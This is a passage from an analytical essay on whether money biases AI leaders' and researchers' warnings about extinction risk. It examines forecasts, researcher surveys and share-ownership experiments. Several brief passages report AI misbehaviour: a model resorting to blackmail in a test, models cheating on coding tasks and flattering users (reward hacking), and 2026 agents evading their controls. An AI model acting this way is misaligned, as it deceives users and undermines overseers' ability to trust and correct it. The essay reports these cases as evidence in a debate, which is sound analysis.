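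Talking like this was awkward for a start-up. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, to see how people reacted, and that many found it "completely bonkers". He valued people who could think comfortably about such things, so the warnings were of some use to DeepMind in finding like-minded people, though they were a poor way to sell the company.

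### Amodei before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. They were Yudkowsky; Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford (MIRI 2014). OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic seven years later.

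Alexander cites this meeting as proof that the heads of AI companies "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), only partly supports him. Amodei took the subject seriously. He spoke of "potentially world-ending AIs" and accepted that a highly intelligent machine could have goals worthless to people. But he spent most of the conversation telling Yudkowsky that the danger was smaller than Yudkowsky thought.

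Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that makes people happy because its programmers have rewarded it for making them smile. Once it becomes powerful enough, it covers the world with smiley faces instead. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because it would need to understand in detail what makes people smile and yet have a crude and brittle goal. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. He also expected that people could inspect an AI's plans and reject the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that the explanations of those plans might be too long and strange for anyone to follow.

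Two of the five, Amodei and Karnofsky, argued for the calmer view and later had stakes in Anthropic. Yudkowsky, the most alarmed, has no known AI fortune. This looks like a selection effect. People who think the problem is serious but solvable have a reason to start a careful AI company, while those who think it nearly hopeless have a reason to stay away.

In July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit funded by donations. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this the likely outcome. He called it a "tail risk", an unlikely event worth preparing for, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He said it was perhaps more likely than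 not that a way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI came closer.

He also told Wiblin that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", partly because AGI might change what money meant. That is easy to say before the money arrives. He already had a smaller financial stake, since he was earning a salary in a field he told listeners was well paid and secure.

Amodei was much more concerned by the time he was running Anthropic. In a 2023 podcast he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. In 2017 he had said he wasn't trying to slow AI down and might even be speeding it up slightly, but in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down.

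Amodei was already backing one part of his September 2026 proposal, coordination between laboratories, nine years earlier. He told Wiblin in a published interview that he hoped to get competing laboratories to cooperate before a race made them careless. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Amodei then hired a policy adviser at OpenAI, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley remembered that Greg Brockman, a senior colleague who is now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the plan would help them raise money and win.

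*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a summary by the blogger jefftk (2017), records what Amodei thought in July 2017 would make the danger worse. He thought the risk would be much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling", meaning more computing power and data. If it needed many new discoveries, there would probably be time to learn how to give machines complicated goals. Scaling then produced the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A critic could point out that Amodei's alarm and his wealth grew together, but someone who held his view in 2017 should have become more worried by 2023 whether or not they owned shares.

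### What an early warning rules out

Legg and Amodei gave their warnings before their companies existed, so they did not invent the worry to sell those companies' shares. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that they warn for profit. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also warned of extinction before they co-founded OpenAI in 2015, though both have changed their emphasis several times since.

The early record doesn't cover most of the people who now work at Anthropic. For those it does cover, it shows only what they thought at the start. Money may since have affected how loudly they express their opinions, when they do so, and which remedies they recommend. Someone who sincerely feared AI in 2013 could still time a warning for the month before a share sale. Amodei, for example, supports limits on chip exports to China, which now help his company, but nothing he said in 2013 or 2017 required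 him to support them.

The common cause described earlier may also apply to Legg. In 2011 he estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He later told TIME that he had first made this forecast more than two decades before the interview, well before he co-founded DeepMind. Given that forecast, starting DeepMind was both a sensible investment and a worrying one. The same belief can explain both his wealth and his worry about AI, without either causing the other.

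People can also foresee profits long before they receive any. In the 2013 conversation, Amodei imagined Google building a vision system as good as a human's within 10 or 20 years and charging people to use it, so he evidently knew that AI would make money for someone. But Amodei, then a biophysicist, could have sought a share of that money without discussing the end of the world with MIRI, which most AI researchers at the time regarded as eccentric.

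### Forecasts that have come due

We can judge whether Amodei was sincere from his views in 2013 and 2017, but to judge whether he was right, we need predictions that were specific enough to be proved wrong.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It released a small version immediately but withheld the full one, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

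OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, which people often cite as the original false alarm about AI, was only that the model might be misused, not that it could cause extinction. Delaying the full model's release may have prevented some misuse, though two graduate students published their own copy in August 2019 and no wave of abuse followed. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but about three years early.

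The motive is harder to judge. The announcement brought OpenAI a lot of publicity. A month later it created a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. But Alexander describes Amodei, who helped lead the research, as anxious "to the point of paranoia" inside the company and always insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. If the caution had been for show, he would probably have dropped it in private.

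The pause letter, an open letter of 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months to allow time to agree on safety rules. No leading developer agreed to pause, and the six months passed without a catastrophe. That does not refute the letter, because it did not predict a disaster by September.

The letter's claims about the present are easier to check. It described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The race continued, and Amodei wrote in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that developers did not understand how their own AI systems worked. The letter's case for urgency was weaker. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months of the proposed pause,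 so a pause would have changed less than either side supposed. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he set up his own AI company, which would have benefited if the leaders had paused.

**AI-written code.** On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12 months. His deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026.

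According to Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 2026, Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. So at Anthropic the first forecast came true at most a year late. Six months after the deadline for "essentially all", the share was still hard to describe that way. Most people took the forecast as a claim about software in general, and by that reading it was much further off. In the spring of 2025 Google and Microsoft put the AI-written share of their own code at roughly a third or less, and most companies had no reason to be ahead of them.

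In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that language models could not learn how the physical world works. His example was that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, which he believed no text explained. He said that even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". GPT-4 could answer such questions by March 2023. LeCun might reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding tables, but he would then need a different test from the one he chose.

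The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* on 10 March 2022. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" from scaling. GPT-4 came out a year and four days later and was far better than anything available when he wrote. Marcus did hedge, and language models still invent facts, one of his main complaints. But by 2026 they were writing nine-tenths of Anthropic's code, which would not have happened if the technology had hit a wall in 2022.

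Marcus did better with a shorter-term prediction. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at the level of GPT-4 and "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025. People can doubt that language models will become powerful and still think that powerful AI would be dangerous. Marcus, for example, signed the pause letter.

In a 2013 conversation with Amodei and Steinhardt, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, the technology behind every leading model today, that "they lost". Steinhardt immediately corrected him, saying "neural networks are the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky also thought a question-answering system with no goals of its own would be extremely hard to build, while Amodei and Steinhardt thought it fairly plausible. The development of chatbots has since supported their view, though people now also use the same models as agents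 that pursue goals.

Yudkowsky predicted better than Amodei whether people would be able to see what an AI was thinking. Amodei expected this to be manageable, but conceded in a 2025 essay that it had not been. Yudkowsky was too gloomy about politics. He thought the danger of AI was beyond governments, but ten years later Britain held an international summit about it.

### Why nobody can score a warning of extinction

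All of these forecasts concern what AI can do or how people would use it. A forecast of extinction is different because only its failure leaves anyone to keep score. Survival does count against the warning, but by very little if the risk was moderate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the past decade carried a 10% risk of extinction and that it carried none. Survival had a 90% chance in the first case and a 100% chance in the second, so afterwards the probability that the danger was real is

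0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Ten years without a catastrophe have lowered the probability from 50% to 47%. Most people who warn of the risk would not accept even that small a drop, because they are warning about machines more capable than any that existed in that time.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they think this makes the warning closer to theology than to science. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in reassuring people, but readers can check their argument. They complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a theory of how training produces alien motives but doesn't test it on anything that exists, and that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as imitation. Barnett and his colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious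 of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including an AI that resorted to blackmail in a test and others that cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and resembles human failings. They also deny that there will be a sharp line between systems too weak to do harm and systems too strong to stop. They give the example of Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but cannot conquer the world. If AI passes through a similar middle stage, they argue, people can find and fix its faults then, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

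The two sides disagree about whether we can predict how stronger systems will behave from how weaker ones do. If we can, part of the warning can be tested. Otherwise, good behaviour today is no reason to expect stronger systems to be safe, and the reassurance is as hard to test as the warning. Neither Barnett and his colleagues nor Yudkowsky can cite an actual superintelligence as evidence, whether one made safe by repeated testing or one that killed people.

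Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters of gradually increasing size that people could plot on a chart, because civilisation would then have time to react. He did not expect them. In 2026, AI agents evaded their controls or did damage that nobody had asked for, on a scale far short of disaster. These incidents make the danger look more real, but they are also the kind of early warning he thought the world would not get.

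Amodei made a prediction of this more modest kind in 2017. He described a boat-racing game in which an AI earned points by hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and kept circling there instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Amodei expected it to appear in much stronger systems. Models have since cheated on coding tasks, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which his own company sells. Even Barnett and his colleagues count reward hacking among the plausible future risks. Amodei's forecast was correct and did not help his business, but reward hacking of this kind is a long way from human extinction.

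### When the mistakes are profitable

Honest forecasters also make mistakes, so a wrong forecast does not reveal a bad motive. The direction of the mistakes is more informative, because if money is biasing someone's judgment, most of their errors should favor their financial interests. The table adds two older forecasts and one that is still unresolved.

| Forecast | Outcome | Who stood to gain from belief in it |
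|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: a machine smarter than any person, more likely than not by 2000 | More than 25 years too early | Nobody much |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | At least three years too early | Vinge a little, as a novelist |
| Legg, 2011: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open | DeepMind |
| OpenAI, 2019: people might misuse GPT-2 | About three years too early | OpenAI, through publicity |
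| LeCun, January 2022: text alone will never teach a model simple physics | Wrong within 14 months | Not Meta, his employer, which was building language models |
| Marcus, March 2022: scaling may be near diminishing returns | Wrong about the next four years | Marcus a little, as a critic and author |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Up to a year late at Anthropic, more elsewhere | Anthropic, which sells coding tools |

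Amodei's is the clearest example of a profitable mistake. Anthropic had released its coding agent two weeks before he spoke and raised $3.5 billion one week before. Customers who believed him would have bought soon, and investors would have paid more for a share of the company. But Good and Vinge also expected too much too soon, though they had no company to promote. Enthusiasts for a technology tend to predict progress too early, whether or not they have a financial stake in it.

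Suppose a chief executive makes five wrong forecasts, and in all five AI arrives later than predicted. If an honest person's wrong forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, the chance that all five would be too early is 1 in 32, about 3%, and we should be suspicious. If honest enthusiasts' wrong forecasts are too early 80% of the time, the chance is 0.8 to the fifth power, about 33%, and the record is weak evidence against the executive. A fair test would put the same questions to enthusiasts with and without shares and see whether those with shares predicted earlier dates.

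Forecasting rapid progress is also different from warning about extinction. The founders of Mechanize, for example, expect AI to automate most work but think the extinction argument is wrong. Amodei usually makes the forecast and the warning together, but the forecast is the part that sells software. His record on capability gives some reason to believe him about how soon powerful systems will arrive, and much less reason to believe him about whether they will turn against people.

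LeCun's mistake, like his other doubts about language models, did not suit the company that was paying him when he made it.

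## Do researchers with industry jobs worry less?

Surveys might show how money affects AI researchers in general, which the views of a few famous forecasters can't. If pay shapes opinion, researchers at companies should worry either more or less than academics. In the best-known survey, the typical answer was the same in both groups.

### Equal medians

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

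Respondents had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives each group's median (middle) answer for each effect. The columns don't add up to 100% because each median is calculated separately.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median in industry | Median in academia |
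|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| Good overall | 30% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were a little more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about the worst one. Their extra hope could come from their pay, or people who expect AI to go well may be more willing to build it for a living.

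Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The industry and academic medians were again both 5%. A gap of a few points between them could have shown up, since researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

AI Impacts had promised to anonymise the results, so an industry researcher could dismiss the risk of extinction without embarrassing an employer. If company researchers privately dismissed the warnings, their median answer should have been lower.

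AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Opinion had changed little since 2023. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. The share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority was 72%, up from 70%.

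Alexander uses the 2024 survey to argue that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey does show that many people outside are concerned, which counts against the idea that people worry only when it helps them sell something. But the sample was mostly academics, and Alexander gives no separate figure for company researchers, so the survey can't show that the two groups are equally concerned, and the evidence for that is still the 2023 comparison.

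The gap is much wider between AI specialists and people skilled at prediction. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 3% among AI experts, 4.75% among specialists in existential risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. This could support the view that careers produce worry, because superforecasters had the least professional connection to the danger. But people who already think extinction is likely are also more apt to choose a career working on the risk, and only 15 of those surveyed were general specialists in existential risk.

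### Who stayed silent, and who paid

Newspapers reported the 2023 survey results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Critics soon objected, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace's summary on an online forum, one reader argued that unconcerned researchers might never have opened the survey.

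AI Impacts had tried to prevent this. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered one small trial group $50 each and another nothing. The money brought in many more replies, so it then offered $50 to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so people with a passion for the subject can't have produced that figure by themselves.

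These checks deal with worried people replying too often. They don't settle what the missing industry researchers think. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied. With an overall response rate of 15%, the share of industry researchers who replied was roughly

0.15 × 0.61 ÷ (0.15 × 0.61 + 0.85) ≈ 10%

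Counting industry answers more heavily to make up for this would hardly change the overall median, because both groups' medians are 5%. But that correction works only if the nine-tenths who didn't reply would have answered like the tenth who did. The true industry median could instead be 1% or 20%, depending on what most of the people who didn't reply would have said. They may have been busy, or wary of giving opinions about their employer's product, and their jobs and citation counts don't show which.

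Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both have had donors with investments in AI companies. AI Impacts calls funding a reasonable concern in general, but says money for this kind of work was easy to find, so it had little reason to please any funder. It adds that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some.

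This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberately favouring funders. It is a weaker answer to the concern about selection, since funders who worry about extinction will naturally support people who think the subject deserves a survey. Grace and colleagues provide more reassurance by having registered their analysis plan publicly, released the questions and anonymised answers, and kept most of the wording unchanged since 2016, when the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%. A funder who wanted alarming results would also have no obvious reason to care whether industry and academia agreed.

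### What equal medians can hide

Working in industry is a poor proxy for owning shares in a leading AI company, because the category includes both someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares and someone who improves fraud detection at a bank. Suppose that 10 of 100 industry researchers own valuable shares, and that owning them lowers each person's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 5% to 1%. Even this large effect would barely change the median for all 100. Academics can have a financial stake too. Some consult for AI companies, and many doctoral students hope to work for one.

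Two groups can also have the same median but very different extremes. Suppose five academics answer 1%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 10%, while five industry researchers answer 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 80%. Both medians are 5%, but the averages are about 5% and 25%. The extremes matter because people with strong views are the most likely to speak in public. In the real survey, 38% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but Grace and colleagues compare academic and industry researchers only by their medians. Anyone could compare the extremes using the public data, if it records where each respondent worked.

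Selection could also hide a real effect of money. A company might attract unusually worried researchers, who put the risk at 10% when they arrive. If their shares then make them more comfortable and they lower their estimate to 5%, the same as the academics', the survey will show no difference. Selection could also hide an effect in the other direction, if a company hires people who start at 2% and learn to talk up the danger.

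The respondents also answered in October 2023, before the largest gains in the value of AI companies. More recent studies have asked about danger without comparing people by what they own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They acknowledge that some panelists may have worked for organisations with commercial interests, and argue that reporting anonymous answers only as totals limits the influence of those interests. Reporting totals keeps one person from swaying the result, but it would preserve a bias that most of the panel shared.

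*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. The interviewers sought diverse perspectives, so the interviews help explain researchers' reasons but not how common each opinion is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of those surveyed by AI Impacts said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, and an overall shift could have happened with or without any influence from money.

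The best recent evidence from inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories, many of them presumably shareholders, were willing to express concern under their own names. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. But signing was voluntary, and we don't know what the employees who didn't sign believe. Signing was also probably safe, since such senior people had signed too. And the petition put little of the signatories' money at risk, because it asked for ways to slow development rather than an actual slowdown.

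### Knowing the arguments

Researchers may disagree about extinction because some know the arguments much better than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he had emailed. He asked how well they knew concepts from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Some 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

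People who knew less about AI safety research were generally less concerned. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

Knowledge and concern are only weakly linked. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Part of the link may exist because worried people have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, which makes the link look stronger than it would in a random sample. Field also gave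 respondents a short text to read, chosen at random from three warnings and an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the warnings would probably have had more effect if ignorance were the main reason people weren't worried.

Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. They too note that concern may lead people to think about the subject, rather than the other way round.

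Field compared academics with people in industry. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and academics averaged 3.27. That fits the idea that industry jobs make people worry less. But industry respondents were less inclined than academics to agree that safety work wastes time, or that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI.

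The industry group probably had only 14 people, since all its published averages are multiples of one-fourteenth. With groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.36 between industry and academia, which is more than the 0.30 that Field found on overstated risks.

### A survey that would test the effect of money

A better survey would ask respondents what shares or options they hold in AI companies, whether they can sell them yet, and roughly how much of their wealth these make up. To test both accusations equally, it would also ask about salaries and grants that depend on other people's fear of AI. It would ask how soon respondents expect very powerful AI, to check for a common cause.

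It would then return to the same people every year, ideally starting with students who have not yet chosen an employer. One model is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which follows a panel of experts and has analysed 1.7 million words of the reasons they gave for their forecasts. Records like these could show whether people's reasons change after they acquire shares, or only their conclusions.

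The panel mostly expects much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warn that superintelligence is imminent. Money could explain that gap, but the leaders may also know more, so the panel's slower forecasts are not necessarily less biased.

Even when a study follows people over time, they still choose when to join or leave a company. Comparing people hired at different share prices could help. Suppose Anthropic promised each new employee $1 million in shares at the current price. Someone hired at the spring 2026 price of $58.90 would have held about $1.4 million at the offering price of $83, while someone hired at $83 would have held $1 million. If the two joined within weeks of each other, the difference in their wealth would be due much more to timing than to their opinions about extinction.

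The survey would have to be large. Suppose that 50% of researchers without shares put the risk at 10% or more, but 40% of those with shares do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a survey would need about 390 people in each group. If only 10% of shareholders replied, it would have to invite 3,900 of them, and Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom are not researchers. Several companies would have to cooperate, or the response rate would have to be much higher.

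Employees will not report their wealth and their fears honestly if their managers might see the answers, so an outside body should run the survey and keep names separate from answers. A funder with no interest in the result should pay for it or, failing that, two funders who hope for opposite results.

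## What experiments show about owning a stake and forming an opinion

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave people AI shares at random and later measured how dangerous they thought AI was, or a poll comparing AI investors' views on the risk of extinction with everyone else's. The best evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, in which researchers gave people shares in solar or oil companies, a reason to want high wheat prices, or a side in a lawsuit. On the whole, these experiments suggest that a stake does shift opinion, usually by a small amount, and that owning AI shares should make people less worried about extinction.

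### What investors say about AI

The closest thing to direct evidence is a series of polls by the nonprofit Just Capital. Quartz reported that in one of them, 80% of investors and 93% of corporate leaders thought AI would be good for society on balance, compared with 58% of the public. Just Capital's January 2026 poll surveyed only 100 institutional investors and 103 executives, alongside 1,000 American adults (Just Capital, 2026), but a 22-point gap between investors and the public is too wide to be chance in samples of that size.

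The gap could be a selection effect, and the question isn't about extinction. Someone can expect AI to be good on balance and still give extinction a 5% chance, as the typical AI researcher does. The comparison is also imprecise, because institutional investors manage other people's money, while many members of the public own AI shares through a pension fund.

By summer 2026, Just Capital found that majorities of all three groups expected a net benefit within five years. Investors still had concerns. Just Capital's Martin Whittaker told Semafor that they were "giving business leaders permission to focus on safety and social stability", but the dangers he described were layoffs, energy prices and inequality.

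### Shares handed out at random

About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or a larger group that received $50 or $100 to hold in Israeli or Palestinian assets. The owners could trade weekly for up to seven weeks. Moves towards peace tend to raise share prices on both sides, so owners had a financial reason to favour parties that wanted negotiations. They answered political questions in a separate survey, which they did not connect with the trading.

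In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of negotiations, and 25% for left-wing ones. Among people assigned assets, the right's share was 4 to 5 percentage points lower and the left's 4 to 6 points higher. The researchers had arranged for some of these people to have no assets left by election day, and their votes shifted at least as much, so the shift doesn't seem to come from people voting to protect their assets.

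Owning shares led people to pay more attention to the economic side of the conflict and to predict larger economic gains from peace. These two changes account for about 30% of their extra support for peace initiatives. Owners also became more willing to accept difficult concessions. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later. If AI shares work in the same way, people who sold them would not quickly return to their earlier opinions.

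Some supporters of President George W. Bush's plan to let people invest part of their pension savings in shares expected it to create a lasting Republican majority, according to *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017). To test whether investing changes political views, Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, ran an experiment on about 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never owned shares. Many received £50 to invest over six weeks, while others traded with pretend money or in assets tied to the results of American sports teams.

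VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* reports that people who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on fairness, inequality and the role of luck, by 11% to 14% of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. The researchers detected no effect of pretend money, and the effect of the sports assets was too small to distinguish from zero. Owners of real shares were also 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting citizens invest their national insurance savings in the stock market, which about 24% of people otherwise supported. How well their own investments did made little difference, and they had apparently come to trust the market more.

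They also turned against regulating and taxing financial markets, but their views on unemployment assistance did not change. An AI shareholder could likewise turn against AI regulation without changing her mind about the danger, so researchers who asked only about policy would mistake a change in values for a change in belief.

The closest parallel to the AI dispute is an experiment with shares in an industry that many people accuse of endangering the world. For *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,806 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. They assigned 1,400 to a control group and offered the rest a portfolio of either oil and gas companies or renewable energy companies, mainly solar. Most portfolios were worth $50 or $100, and about a fifth were pretend. If owners defend their own companies, the oil shareholders should have become less concerned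 about the climate.

They became more supportive of climate action, by 0.057 standard deviations on an index that combined beliefs, policy preferences and donations. The solar shareholders moved the same way by 0.089. Both effects are small compared with the difference between Republicans and Democrats, which is about one standard deviation on most of the index's components. The difference between the two kinds of shareholder is smaller still, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

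Hanlon and colleagues think the owners learned something. Compared with the control group, they read more financial news, relied less on social media for news and estimated the companies' carbon emissions more accurately. People with pretend portfolios, who had the same information, changed only about half as much. The researchers conclude that motivated reasoning is unlikely to explain their results.

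Self-interest can't explain why the oil shareholders became greener, but it could still have had a small effect. If learning moved everyone up by 0.073, and self-interest moved solar owners up by a further 0.016 and oil owners down by 0.016, the result would match the observed figures. Learning would then be more than four times as strong as self-interest. The true effect of self-interest could also be zero. Or it could be somewhat larger, because halfway through the experiment participants were allowed to trade one kind of share for the other, and by the end, people who had started with solar shares held nearly 40% of their portfolios in oil and gas.

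Whether a small AI shareholding would make a member of the public more worried therefore depends on what she reads because of it. If professional investors seldom ask about an AI apocalypse, as one analyst told Axios, she may learn little about extinction from the financial pages. An engineer at Anthropic already knows a lot about AI and will not learn much more from owning shares. Learning affected the oil shareholders' opinions more than self-interest did, but it has less scope to change hers.

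### Wanting something to be true

A price forecast has a correct answer, so researchers can pay people for accuracy, which they can't do with opinions about fairness or climate policy. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of what they took to be past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later date. About half played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and the rest played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Nobody could influence the price, and everybody earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had a financial reason to forecast honestly.

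The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. This excludes 13 students who later admitted deliberately skewing their forecasts; including them, the gap was £390. A cautious farmer has some reason to guess low, because the bonus then makes up for a bad harvest price, so the forecasts may understate how much the two groups' beliefs differed.

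| Part of the experiment | Gap between farmers and bakers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus of up to £1 | £298 |
| Accuracy bonus of up to £5 | £645 |
| Charts that left students less uncertain | £269 |
| Charts that left students more uncertain | £635 |
| Less confident students | £276 |
| More confident students | £628 |

Paying students five times as much for accuracy did not remove the bias. The bias appeared to increase, though that may be chance. One leading theory, that people weigh the comfort of a false belief against what they lose by holding it, predicts that the bias should have shrunk to a fifth, and the data contradict this. The bias was clearly larger when the charts were harder to read, and there is weaker evidence that it was larger among confident students. Students with half as large a stake in the price showed about half the bias, but there were too few of them to be sure that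 the size of the stake mattered.

Much of the AI dispute is about a threat rather than the kind of gain a farmer hopes for. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2022), Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues studied threats in four experiments with 1,116 participants. Participants had to say which of two kinds of pattern had appeared on a screen. One kind brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in three of the experiments, of losing money. A wrong answer did not prevent the shock, and right answers earned a bonus. People were still worse at recognising the pattern that threatened them, especially when the image was ambiguous.

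In three of the experiments, larger bonuses for accuracy made people slower and more attentive but no less biased, even though the largest bonus was up to 200 times the smallest. In the other experiment, participants could find the right answer by laborious counting. About 40% of them counted more often when the bonus was higher, and they became more accurate and less prone to wishful thinking. Paying for accuracy seems to help when extra work can settle the question.

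Experiments don't always find wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues cite one by Alexander Coutts that found it in only one of three tasks, and one by Kai Barron that found no sign of it when people revised their estimates of how likely they were to win money. Some participants in Engelmann and colleagues' own research did the opposite and saw the threatening pattern too readily. People who were wishful about shocks also didn't worry any less about climate change, which is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to a distant catastrophe.

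### Being given a side

Farmers and bakers gained from a fact about the world. Because many people in the AI dispute gain instead from the decisions of others, such as legislators, customers or donors, a lawsuit is a better model for them.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired up 98 business students and had one member of each pair play a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000 over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before bargaining, each guessed what a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned money or course credit for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs given no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess averaged about $21,800 more than the defendant's, and 35% failed to settle.

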